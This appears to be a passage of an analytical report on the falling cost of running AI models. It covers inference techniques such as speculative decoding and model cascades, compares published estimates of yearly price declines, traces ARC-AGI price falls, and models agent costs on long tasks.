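A model normally fetches its weights again for each token it generates, because each token depends on the one before. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one fetch. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely it was to generate that token itself. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. This rule leaves the statistical distribution of the output unchanged, so the method does not reduce quality.

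The average time per token is the drafting time plus the checking time, divided by the number of tokens gained in each round. The number of tokens gained depends on the text. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a small model accepted 77% of drafted tokens in mathematics, 68% in code and 46% in ordinary chat.

Cheng and colleagues then tried their system on DeepSeek's live traffic. It drafts five tokens at a time, and a scheduler decides how many to check based on how likely they are to be accepted and how busy the chips are. At a guaranteed speed of 80 tokens per second for each user, V4-Flash produced 51% more text in total than with DeepSeek's previous drafter, which guessed one token ahead. DeepSeek had drafted only one token because longer fixed-length drafts lowered total output when many people were using the service. When chips are busy, checking tokens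 that end up rejected uses capacity that could have served other users. Tumkur and colleagues tried a simpler method, which guesses by copying from earlier text, and found no gain.

### Shorter reasoning

The techniques so far make each token cheaper, but a model can also use fewer tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to follow an effort setting from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model lost reward for every token of reasoning, and the penalty was heavier at lower settings. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased its score on DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. If cost is proportional to the tokens written, the lower setting costs less than half as much per solved task. Going to 100 from the next setting below made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for only marginal gains.

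Newer models also need less reasoning for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

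### Why savings do not simply multiply

Suppose each token takes a chip 1 millisecond of fetching weights, 1 millisecond of fetching stored context and 0.4 milliseconds of arithmetic. The arithmetic runs alongside the fetching, so the token takes 2 milliseconds. The operator then makes three changes, each of which halves one or both of the fetching times:

| After this change | Weights | Stored context | Arithmetic | Time per token |
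|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms | 0.4 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Weights in half as many bits | 0.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Stored context half the size | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Speculation that checks three tokens and keeps two | 0.25 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms |

If the model also learns to solve the task with half as many tokens, the task becomes 6.7 times cheaper overall, compared with the 16 times expected from multiplying four twofold savings. Only the shorter reasoning delivers its full saving, because each token removed eliminates both fetching from memory and arithmetic. The other changes reduce fetching until arithmetic becomes the limit, and speculative decoding adds more arithmetic.

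Some techniques, such as batching and speculative decoding, compete for the same idle arithmetic capacity. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) notes that checking one more drafted token adds almost no time in a small batch but much more in a large one. Other techniques work well together. For example, shrinking the stored context allows the larger batches that mixture-of-experts models need.

Published savings figures are also hard to combine because researchers measure them on different models, chips and tasks. When Tumkur and colleagues put the savings on one scale, 9 of 15 combinations of techniques were among the best available trade-offs, compared with 9 of 21 techniques used alone. This suggests that combining techniques usually helps, though the study simulated many of the combinations rather than measuring them.

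### Sending easy tasks to a small model

An operator can also save money by using a large model only where a small one fails. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues studied this in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. On issues that would take an engineer under 15 minutes, their small model, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters), solved 62%, and their large one, GLM-4.7 (355 billion), solved 77%. On issues that would take more than an hour, the small model solved 2% and the large one solved 36%.

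In the cascade, the small model tries every task first. If it runs out of time or its solution fails the tests, the large model starts again from scratch. Zhou and colleagues simulated this from recorded runs on 466 of the tasks:

| Method | Chip-hours | Saving | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 2,585 | – | 71.2% |
| Cascade, two-hour limit | 2,160 | 16.4% | 73.4% |
| Router that knows each task's difficulty | 2,122 | 17.9% | 73.4% |

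The cascade cut costs by 33.5% on the easy tasks. The overall saving is modest because the small model's failed attempts also cost money and the tasks it can solve tend to be cheap for the large model too. The cascade also doubled the average time per task, from 42 to 85 minutes, which matters less for work that runs in the background.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark's own tests, which let the cascade check every solution and pass on the failures. A company seldom has a complete set of tests for a new task, so it would also have to pay for a review to find the small model's mistakes, and that could easily cost more than the cascade saves. The timeout contributed little, because the largest saving came with a limit of two hours, which was already the maximum for any run. The chip-hours are also too high in absolute terms, because Zhou and colleagues counted whole chips for each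 task even when several tasks were sharing them.

Routing may work better within a task. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that small ones could already handle most short, structured uses of tools. Larger models did better mainly on long plans with many constraints, though even they were unreliable there. An agent could therefore use a small model for routine steps and a large one for planning.

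### How far costs can fall

Several of these savings are available only once. An operator that already runs full batches, reuses its stored context and keeps its weights in 4 bits can save little more with those methods. Smaller models and shorter reasoning have no such obvious limit, but Epoch AI suspects that a model below some size cannot be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it.

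Errors accumulate over a long task, which is one reason to expect a minimum model size. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% does so 90% of the time. According to research reviewed in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), larger models are more reliable at each step. In *Stratos* (2025), models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters missed a target for mathematical accuracy even after distillation. *AgenticQwen* (2026) found that open-ended work and very long texts remained difficult for models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

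But training matters as well as size. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents using online tools, a model with 4 billion parameters beat every model with 7 or 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues found that the best models under 40 billion parameters went from solving almost no SWE-bench issues in mid-2024 to 61% by early 2026. If there is a minimum size for a given job, it has been falling, and nobody has shown where it will stop. Large models still do better on the hardest work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 31%, compared with 52% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

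Distilled models can also be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters, trained on just 37 of its teacher's solutions, had about half the teacher's success rate on 44 tasks unlike those in its training. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that students inherit a teacher's difficulty in recovering from disrupted reasoning, even when they have seen only its correct answers, and that their benchmark scores did not reveal the problem. Epoch AI therefore thinks that part of the measured fall in costs may reflect benchmarks that overstate distilled models' abilities. A firm that switches to a cheaper model with the same score may end up paying for more failures and review.

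Hardware limits how far the cost of running a model can fall. Even with perfect batching and no stored context to fetch, a model with 16 billion active parameters costs about 1.8 cents per million tokens on an H100 at $2 an hour, using 16-bit arithmetic. Electricity is a small part of that, because the chip draws about 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour before cooling at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Operators are therefore much closer to the limit set by chip prices than to the one set by energy. Once they reach it, only cheaper or faster chips, or models that do less arithmetic per task, can reduce the cost further.

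## Market prices for a fixed benchmark score

Researchers need price records rather than engineering measurements to tell how fast buyers' costs fall, because a seller that cuts its running costs can keep the saving as profit. They choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that had reached it by each date. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold. The estimates vary partly because the studies priced different things over different periods, and partly because the first price of a new capability is often far above what later sellers charge.

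### Prices per token

Epoch AI published the best-known series in March 2025. It covers six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI took the scores of several well-known models and recorded the price per million tokens of later, cheaper models that matched each score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

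In the raw prices behind the 40-fold figure, GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher and cost $0.12. That is a 310-fold fall in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. The published rate is higher because Epoch AI fitted a line through all the prices, which falls from $53 to $0.08.

The figure of 900 appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, for which the data contain only four models. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024, about 60-fold in seven months. At that pace, it would fall more than 900-fold in a year, but the data cover less than a year. The slowest falls, around ninefold a year, are for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached in 2023, and those data cover about a year and a half. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

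Epoch AI tracked the price per token, though, while customers pay for finished work. This made little difference when most models answered straight away, but reasoning models write far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI has since acknowledged this problem and says the series is also probably unusually vulnerable to models tuned to the benchmarks or trained on leaked questions.

Token prices can also understate progress. Between the two OpenAI models compared earlier on FrontierMath, the price per token almost tripled, but the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so the total cost still fell about threefold.

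A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who made the comparison for Epoch AI, puts the general trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that the first capable model does for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Denain gives the two cautions mentioned earlier, about a minimum model size and benchmarks that overstate the ability of distilled models.

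### Prices for a whole benchmark run

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a model through a benchmark once by multiplying token counts by token prices. They took the token counts from Epoch AI's records, which list how much each model read and wrote during a test. They took the prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what sellers charge. The pages run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the researchers used the lowest available price on each date.

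They did this for three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. The others are a set of practice problems for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, which has only 21 prices for 19 models. The researchers left out free offers and price rises. The rises mostly happened when a cheap seller dropped an old model, so a customer who depended on that model would have seen prices fall more slowly than the data show.

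They then fitted the equation

log *P* = *a* + *b* × logit(*S*) + *c* × *t* + error,

where *P* is the cost of the run, *S* is the score as a fraction, and *t* is time in years. The logit, ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, because raising a score from 90% to 95% usually takes far more computation than raising it from 50% to 55%. The term with *b* accounts for better models costing more. What remains is *c*, the yearly change in the price of a given score. If *c* is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

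The main estimates include only models on the price–performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues dropped a model if an earlier one had scored higher and cost less, because a buyer comparing the two would choose the earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, models on the price–performance frontier | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
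| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no fall in the price of fixing software, the most commercially important of the three tasks.

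Restricting the sample also makes the trend steeper, partly because it keeps only the models that set new records for price or score. Gundlach and colleagues think the excluded models were built for other purposes, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks do not test. For a firm that chooses models for such reasons, the last column may be a better guide to its costs.

Their estimates are well below most of Epoch AI's. They attribute the difference to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, having almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and using data that begin a year later.

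The later start probably matters a lot, because most of the early fall in Epoch AI's data happened before Gundlach and colleagues' first price. In that data, the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell from $37.50 to $0.50 in the first year, a 75-fold drop. Over the next nine months it fell only to $0.12, a rate of about sixfold a year, which is close to the 5.3 in the table.

The same pattern may explain why prices for high scores fell faster. When the researchers divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and tracked the cheapest models in each, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The record for a high band starts when a model, often an expensive one, first reaches it, so it includes the steep early cuts. Models with low scores had been on sale for a year or more before the data begin, so the record misses their early cuts. The researchers suggest another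 explanation, that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs have helped the stronger models more.

### Separating algorithms, chips and competition

To find out how much of the fall came from thinner margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis for open-weight models alone. Competition should hold the prices of these models close to cost, so a fall in their prices should mean that they have become cheaper to run. On the price–performance frontier, open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 times cheaper on AIME. The researchers removed the effect of better chips and attributed the remainder, slightly over threefold a year, to algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight ones gives an estimate of competition's effect on prices.

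| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total price fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here includes data and distillation, as before, and also most of the engineering techniques in the previous section.

The adjustment for chips contains a small error. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied by 0.7 because they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Their source is an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Correcting this raises the factor for algorithms from 3.2 to about 3.5. The adjustment also assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper, so it would need to be reversed for a period when prices for computing capacity rise.

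The assumption that open-weight prices equal costs is a bigger problem. A reader of the team's earlier work questioned it, and Gundlach agreed that many sellers set prices for fast service, which costs more to provide. For example, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* currently lists $0.18 per million output tokens for an immediate answer and $0.09 for customers who can wait 24 hours. Even the lower price is about six times the cost of the arithmetic alone on a rented H100, by the method in the previous section. The difference has to cover memory traffic, idle chips and profit, any of which could have shrunk during 2024 and 2025. If sellers of open-weight models were also cutting their margins, part of the threefold gain came from competition.

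The estimate also depends on which models are included. When all open-weight models are included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Removing the contribution of chips leaves a factor of 0.85, which would imply, implausibly, that algorithms had been getting worse.

A different method can give a much higher figure. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared old and new open-weight models at mid-2025 prices, when all of them ran on current chips, so hardware could not explain the differences. A regression on scores in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, showed prices falling three- to fourfold a year. Tracking the cheapest models in separate score bands gave annual falls of 7- to 28-fold, with an average of about 12-fold. Prices for input tokens fell almost twice as fast as those for output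 tokens, so the cost of jobs that mostly involve reading, such as summarising long documents, probably fell faster than the cost of jobs that need long reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues support the threefold figure with an outside study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after accounting for hardware. That is only about 1.8-fold a year. Threefold a year is still a reasonable central estimate for gains from algorithms, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

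### The price cuts of July 2026

More recent prices reflect both competition and technical progress. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, by 80%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two models almost the same score on its capability index, 50 for V4 Flash and 51 for Luna. Even after OpenAI's cut, a task cost about 60% less with V4 Flash than with Luna.

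ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, had listed its first results for the GPT-5.6 family three weeks earlier. It also lists a new version of Luna dated July 30, so some of the saving may come from a more efficient model. But a fivefold price cut in three weeks is much faster than algorithms or chips improve, so most of it probably came from a lower profit margin.

V4 Flash's progress looks more technical. The April version scored 40 on the same index, and the July version has the same architecture and token prices. According to *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* (Joos, 2026), the July version also uses 12% fewer tokens. It scored six points more than V4 Pro, a DeepSeek model with almost four times as many active parameters, so buyers could get better performance than V4 Pro's earlier level at the small model's price.

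Much of V4 Flash's price advantage comes from its discount for text that the seller has already processed and stored. DeepSeek takes 98% off the normal input price for such text, while most sellers take off 90%. For the agent described earlier, which adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, 2.45 million of the 2.55 million input tokens are repeats. The input costs the same as 345,000 full-price tokens with a 90% discount and 149,000 with a 98% discount. At equal list prices, the larger discount therefore cuts the input bill by 57%. DeepSeek can afford it partly because its models need little space for stored context.

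Prices rise sharply above this level of capability. Willison, a software developer who follows model releases, described a chart of scores and costs on which V4 Flash costs about $0.028 per task. Most models that score higher, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. A firm that needs a slightly better model could therefore pay more than ten times as much.

### The rising cost of the best score

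While any given score became cheaper to reach, the best available score became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The questions stayed the same, so the increase came from larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but a new record needs 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last. These rates are rough, because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests.

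The researchers also estimated how much of the improvement in scores went together with higher spending. They first fitted the scores to time alone,

logit(*S*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + error,

and then added the cost of the run:

logit(*S*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × log *P* + error.

If models improve mainly because users spend more on each answer, *b* should shrink in the second equation, which holds the cost of the run constant. For models on the GPQA Diamond price–performance frontier, it fell from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. A score of 50% rises to 79% within a year at the first rate, but only to 66% at the second.

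The effect was much smaller on the other tests. The rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models at mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of each use. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score of a $1 model from three months earlier.

The GPQA Diamond result is only an association. Expensive models also tend to have had more training and better data, and the regression cannot separate those advantages from the spending on each answer. When the regression included only the seven record-holding models, adding cost left the rate unchanged at 1.00, but seven models are too few to settle the question.

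A business with a fixed dollar budget therefore sees slower progress than the record scores suggest, at least on some kinds of work.

### Faster and slower estimates

Costs fell much faster on two coding benchmarks than in *The Price of Progress*. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, receives the results and tries again, with up to five attempts in total. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. By mid-2025, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014. Across all score levels, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. The halving time was similar on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with about a year of cost data.

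These costs are for whole tasks, so they already account for the number of tokens, which therefore cannot explain the difference. The choice of starting point can probably explain it. For each score level, the analysis measures later costs against the cost of the first model to reach that level, so it captures the steep early cuts at every level.

The estimated rate of decline also depends heavily on whether the analyst fitting the line treats scatter in the data as error in the costs or error in the dates. For WeirdML, the two choices give halving times of 2.4 and 1.7 months, or yearly falls of 33-fold and about 150-fold. For Aider Polyglot, they give 2.4 and 1.0 months, and at the shorter halving time costs would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year.

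At the other extreme, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices took more than a year to halve. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. The price per token halved every 1.10 years among economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year), every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6-fold), and every 3.59 years among flagship models (1.2-fold). The flagship trend is very weak, explaining only 3% of the variation in prices.

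These rates are low because Du did not hold capability constant. This year's economy model is far better than last year's, and comparing their prices misses that improvement. Du also defined the tiers largely by price. A flagship model is one that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap enough leaves the tier and no longer pulls its average down. The sorting is inconsistent too, since GPT-4, at $30, appears as an example of both the flagship and the middle tier. The tiers are useful for studying what sellers charge for different grades of product, but not for predicting when a particular job becomes cheap.

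Du's evidence on competition is more useful. The strongest break in the price trend, according to a statistical test, came in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning came from market power, since otherwise nobody could have sold it so cheaply at a profit. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run.

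Du also attributes almost none of the price fall to cheaper chips and slightly more than 100% of it to productivity. But productivity here means any part of the fall that hardware costs don't explain. That includes shrinking profit margins, so the figure can't be used to tell how much of the fall came from better algorithms.

| Estimate | Item priced | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Tokens in a price tier, any quality | 2020–2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
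| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run at a given score | 2024–2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Benchmark run at a given score | 2025 | about 5 times |
| WeirdML data | Whole task at a given score | 2023–2025 | 33 to 150 times |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens at a given score | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 times |

For a capability that has been on sale for about a year, the best-supported estimate is that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though about a third to a half of that fall may depend on further cuts in margins and cheaper chips. The price of a capability that has only just appeared could fall much more in the first year, depending on how wasteful the first system was.

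### ARC-AGI-1 from thousands of dollars to two cents

The longest recorded price fall for a difficult capability comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but GPT-4o solved 5% of the puzzles in 2024.

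In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, for about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it used 172 times as much computing and solved 87.5%, for $4,560 per puzzle.

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate the price. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same page, which put the larger run at about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the token prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and that May *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The current figures use the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, which comes to $4,560 per puzzle at that price.

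Later models reached similar or better scores at much lower prices:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). From the first row to the last, the price fell 228,000-fold in 19 months, or about 2,100-fold a year. That rate is more than twice the top of Epoch AI's range, but it depends heavily on the first run, in which o3 tried each puzzle over a thousand times. From the smaller run, at $26, the price fell 1,300-fold, or about 86-fold a year, and V4 Flash scored 13 points higher than o3 did in that run.

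The price in the table fell almost 600-fold between December 2025 and July 2026, so the decline did not slow in the second year, whereas it had for GPT-4's science score. The actual decline was probably smoother, because GPT-5.2 Pro was a premium product and cheaper models may already have come close to its score.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger o3 run cost about 900 times that, and the smaller one cost five times as much. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person, but Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than half as much, and V4 Flash costs 1/250 as much. The price of a score of 87.5% fell below the human price roughly a year after a model first reached it. A program checks the answers, so there is no review cost to add.

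Part of this fall may reflect preparation for the test. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later developers had the same puzzles and a well-known target. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 whose puzzles nobody had seen when o3 set its record, provides some evidence that preparation doesn't explain the whole fall. The best of the commercial models that ARC Prize compared in mid-2025 solved 8.6% of the new puzzles, at $1.93 each. A year later, V4 Flash solved 61.4% at $0.04 each.

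Models that score similarly on the first version of the test can score very differently on the third, ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek's September model, V4.1 Flash, at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 98.5% of the leading models. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 3.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 almost 98%. An updated version of the DeepSeek model in October reached only 5.8%. The cheap model is therefore no use at any price for work that resembles ARC-AGI-3, although a price comparison based on ARC-AGI-1 alone would make it look like a near substitute for the leading models.

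## Why longer tasks can cost more per hour of work

An agent's cost per hour of human work stays the same on longer tasks only if the agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long, and is just as likely to succeed. But on a longer task the agent may have to reread a growing history at every step, may fail more often and have to start again, and may need more reasoning to succeed at all. Each of these can raise the cost per hour, though measurements suggest the increase is often smaller than the simplest formulas imply.

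### Rereading a growing history

Suppose each step adds *s* tokens to the agent's history, and the agent rereads all of it every time. Over *n* steps, the input comes to

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If *s* is 1,000, the agent reads 5.05 million tokens over 100 steps and 20.1 million over 200. A task twice as long therefore needs about four times as much input, so the input per hour of human work about doubles.

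Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper, but the amount of it still grows with each step. With a 90% discount on repeated text, the input for 100 steps costs as much as 595,000 full-price tokens, and the input for 200 steps costs as much as 2.19 million, or 3.7 times as much. With a 98% discount, the input for 200 steps costs 3.0 times as much as for 100. Rereading accounts for more than half of the input cost after about 20 steps with the 90% discount and about 100 steps with the 98% discount.

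Agents can stop the number of tokens they read per step from growing by summarising their older history. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested agents that did this whenever their history passed 130,000 tokens. If each summary took 10,000 tokens and each step added 1,000, an agent would read about 70,000 tokens per step on average, however long the task. Over 1,000 steps, it would read about 69 million tokens, compared with 500 million without summarising, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

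A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, which for GPT-5.6 Sol is a million tokens. When a task involves more text than that, the model has to rely on summaries, which lose detail. Ord guesses that models benefit less from further thinking beyond this point.

### How many tokens agents use

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and most of the extra tokens were input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was on average the largest cost in every phase, although each output token cost dozens of times more than a cached one. The cost of rereading rose steadily during a run, and the total cost jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote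 long outputs.

The number of tokens also varied a lot between runs. The most expensive of the four runs on an issue typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

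The estimated time a human would need for an issue only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used on it. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. About 7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. The average cost per hour of work can therefore differ greatly from the hourly cost of a particular job.

Buyers cannot rely on agents to predict the cost either. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate their token use, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. A trial run gives buyers a better prediction. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a single 11-cent run on a new task predicted the cost under other instructions and effort settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial.

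The evidence conflicts on whether token use grows faster than task length. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, found that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. It found that token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long would therefore need between five and ten times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour would halve at the low end and stay the same at the high end. If rereading the full history accounted for most token use, the power would be close to 2.

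AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. This would imply that token use grows as task length to the power of about 1.7 or more, which does not match the measured range. The measured range is the better evidence, but it covers only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and it leaves out long tasks that would have taken more tokens than the agents were allowed. A typical agent's token use per hour of work could therefore still rise with task length.

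### Paying for failed attempts

Even if every attempt cost the same per hour, longer tasks would cost more per hour of completed work because agents fail at them more often. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. If *h* is the agent's time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *T* is 0.5^(*T*/*h*). Doubling the length of the task squares this chance, so an agent that completes a task half the time would complete one twice as long only a quarter of the time.

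The agent then needs 2^(*T*/*h*) attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c* per human hour, the hourly cost per success is

*c* × 2^(*T*/*h*),

which comes to 2*c* for a task as long as the horizon, 4*c* for one twice as long and 16*c* for one four times as long.

A longer horizon makes such tasks much cheaper: if *h* doubles, the cost in the last case falls from 16*c* to 4*c*. METR estimates that the horizon of recent models doubles every three to four months, whereas prices that fall 5- to 10-fold a year take seven to ten months to produce the same fourfold saving. This comparison assumes that the new model costs no more per attempt, but the best model on the market may cost more.

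The formula also gives the longest task for which an agent is cheaper than a person who costs *w* per hour:

*T* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*).

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, takes 80 steps per human hour at $0.22 each, or $17.60 an hour, with a five-hour horizon and a person who costs $150 an hour. The limit is then about 15 hours. Doubling the horizon doubles it to about 31 hours, while halving the price adds only five hours. To reach 31 hours through price cuts alone, the price would have to fall 8.5-fold. (Stakenborg's text says that a ten-hour horizon moves the limit to 40 to 60 hours, but the formula doesn't support this.)

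These figures assume that the agent always works to the end, that someone then notices any failure at no cost, and that the next attempt starts from scratch. If a test caught each failure as soon as it happened, the hourly cost for a task four horizons long would be about 5.4*c* instead of 16*c*. Dividing the task into four equal parts and checking each before starting the next would reduce the hourly cost to 2*c*. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. Handing work from one part to the next uses up some of the saving, and some tasks can't be divided cleanly.

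Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. Every model in the study by Bai and colleagues used more tokens on the 100 issues that no model solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model.

The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. This clustering makes retrying more expensive, as GPT-5's uneven results do. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. If every task had the average 50% chance, each would take two attempts on average, but with this mix, retrying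 every task until it succeeds takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task.

### Whether failures become rarer during a task

Ord found that the half-life model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. The model predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success is about a third of its horizon at 50%, but METR measured it at about a fifth. Success therefore seems to decline more gradually with task length than the model predicts, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones.

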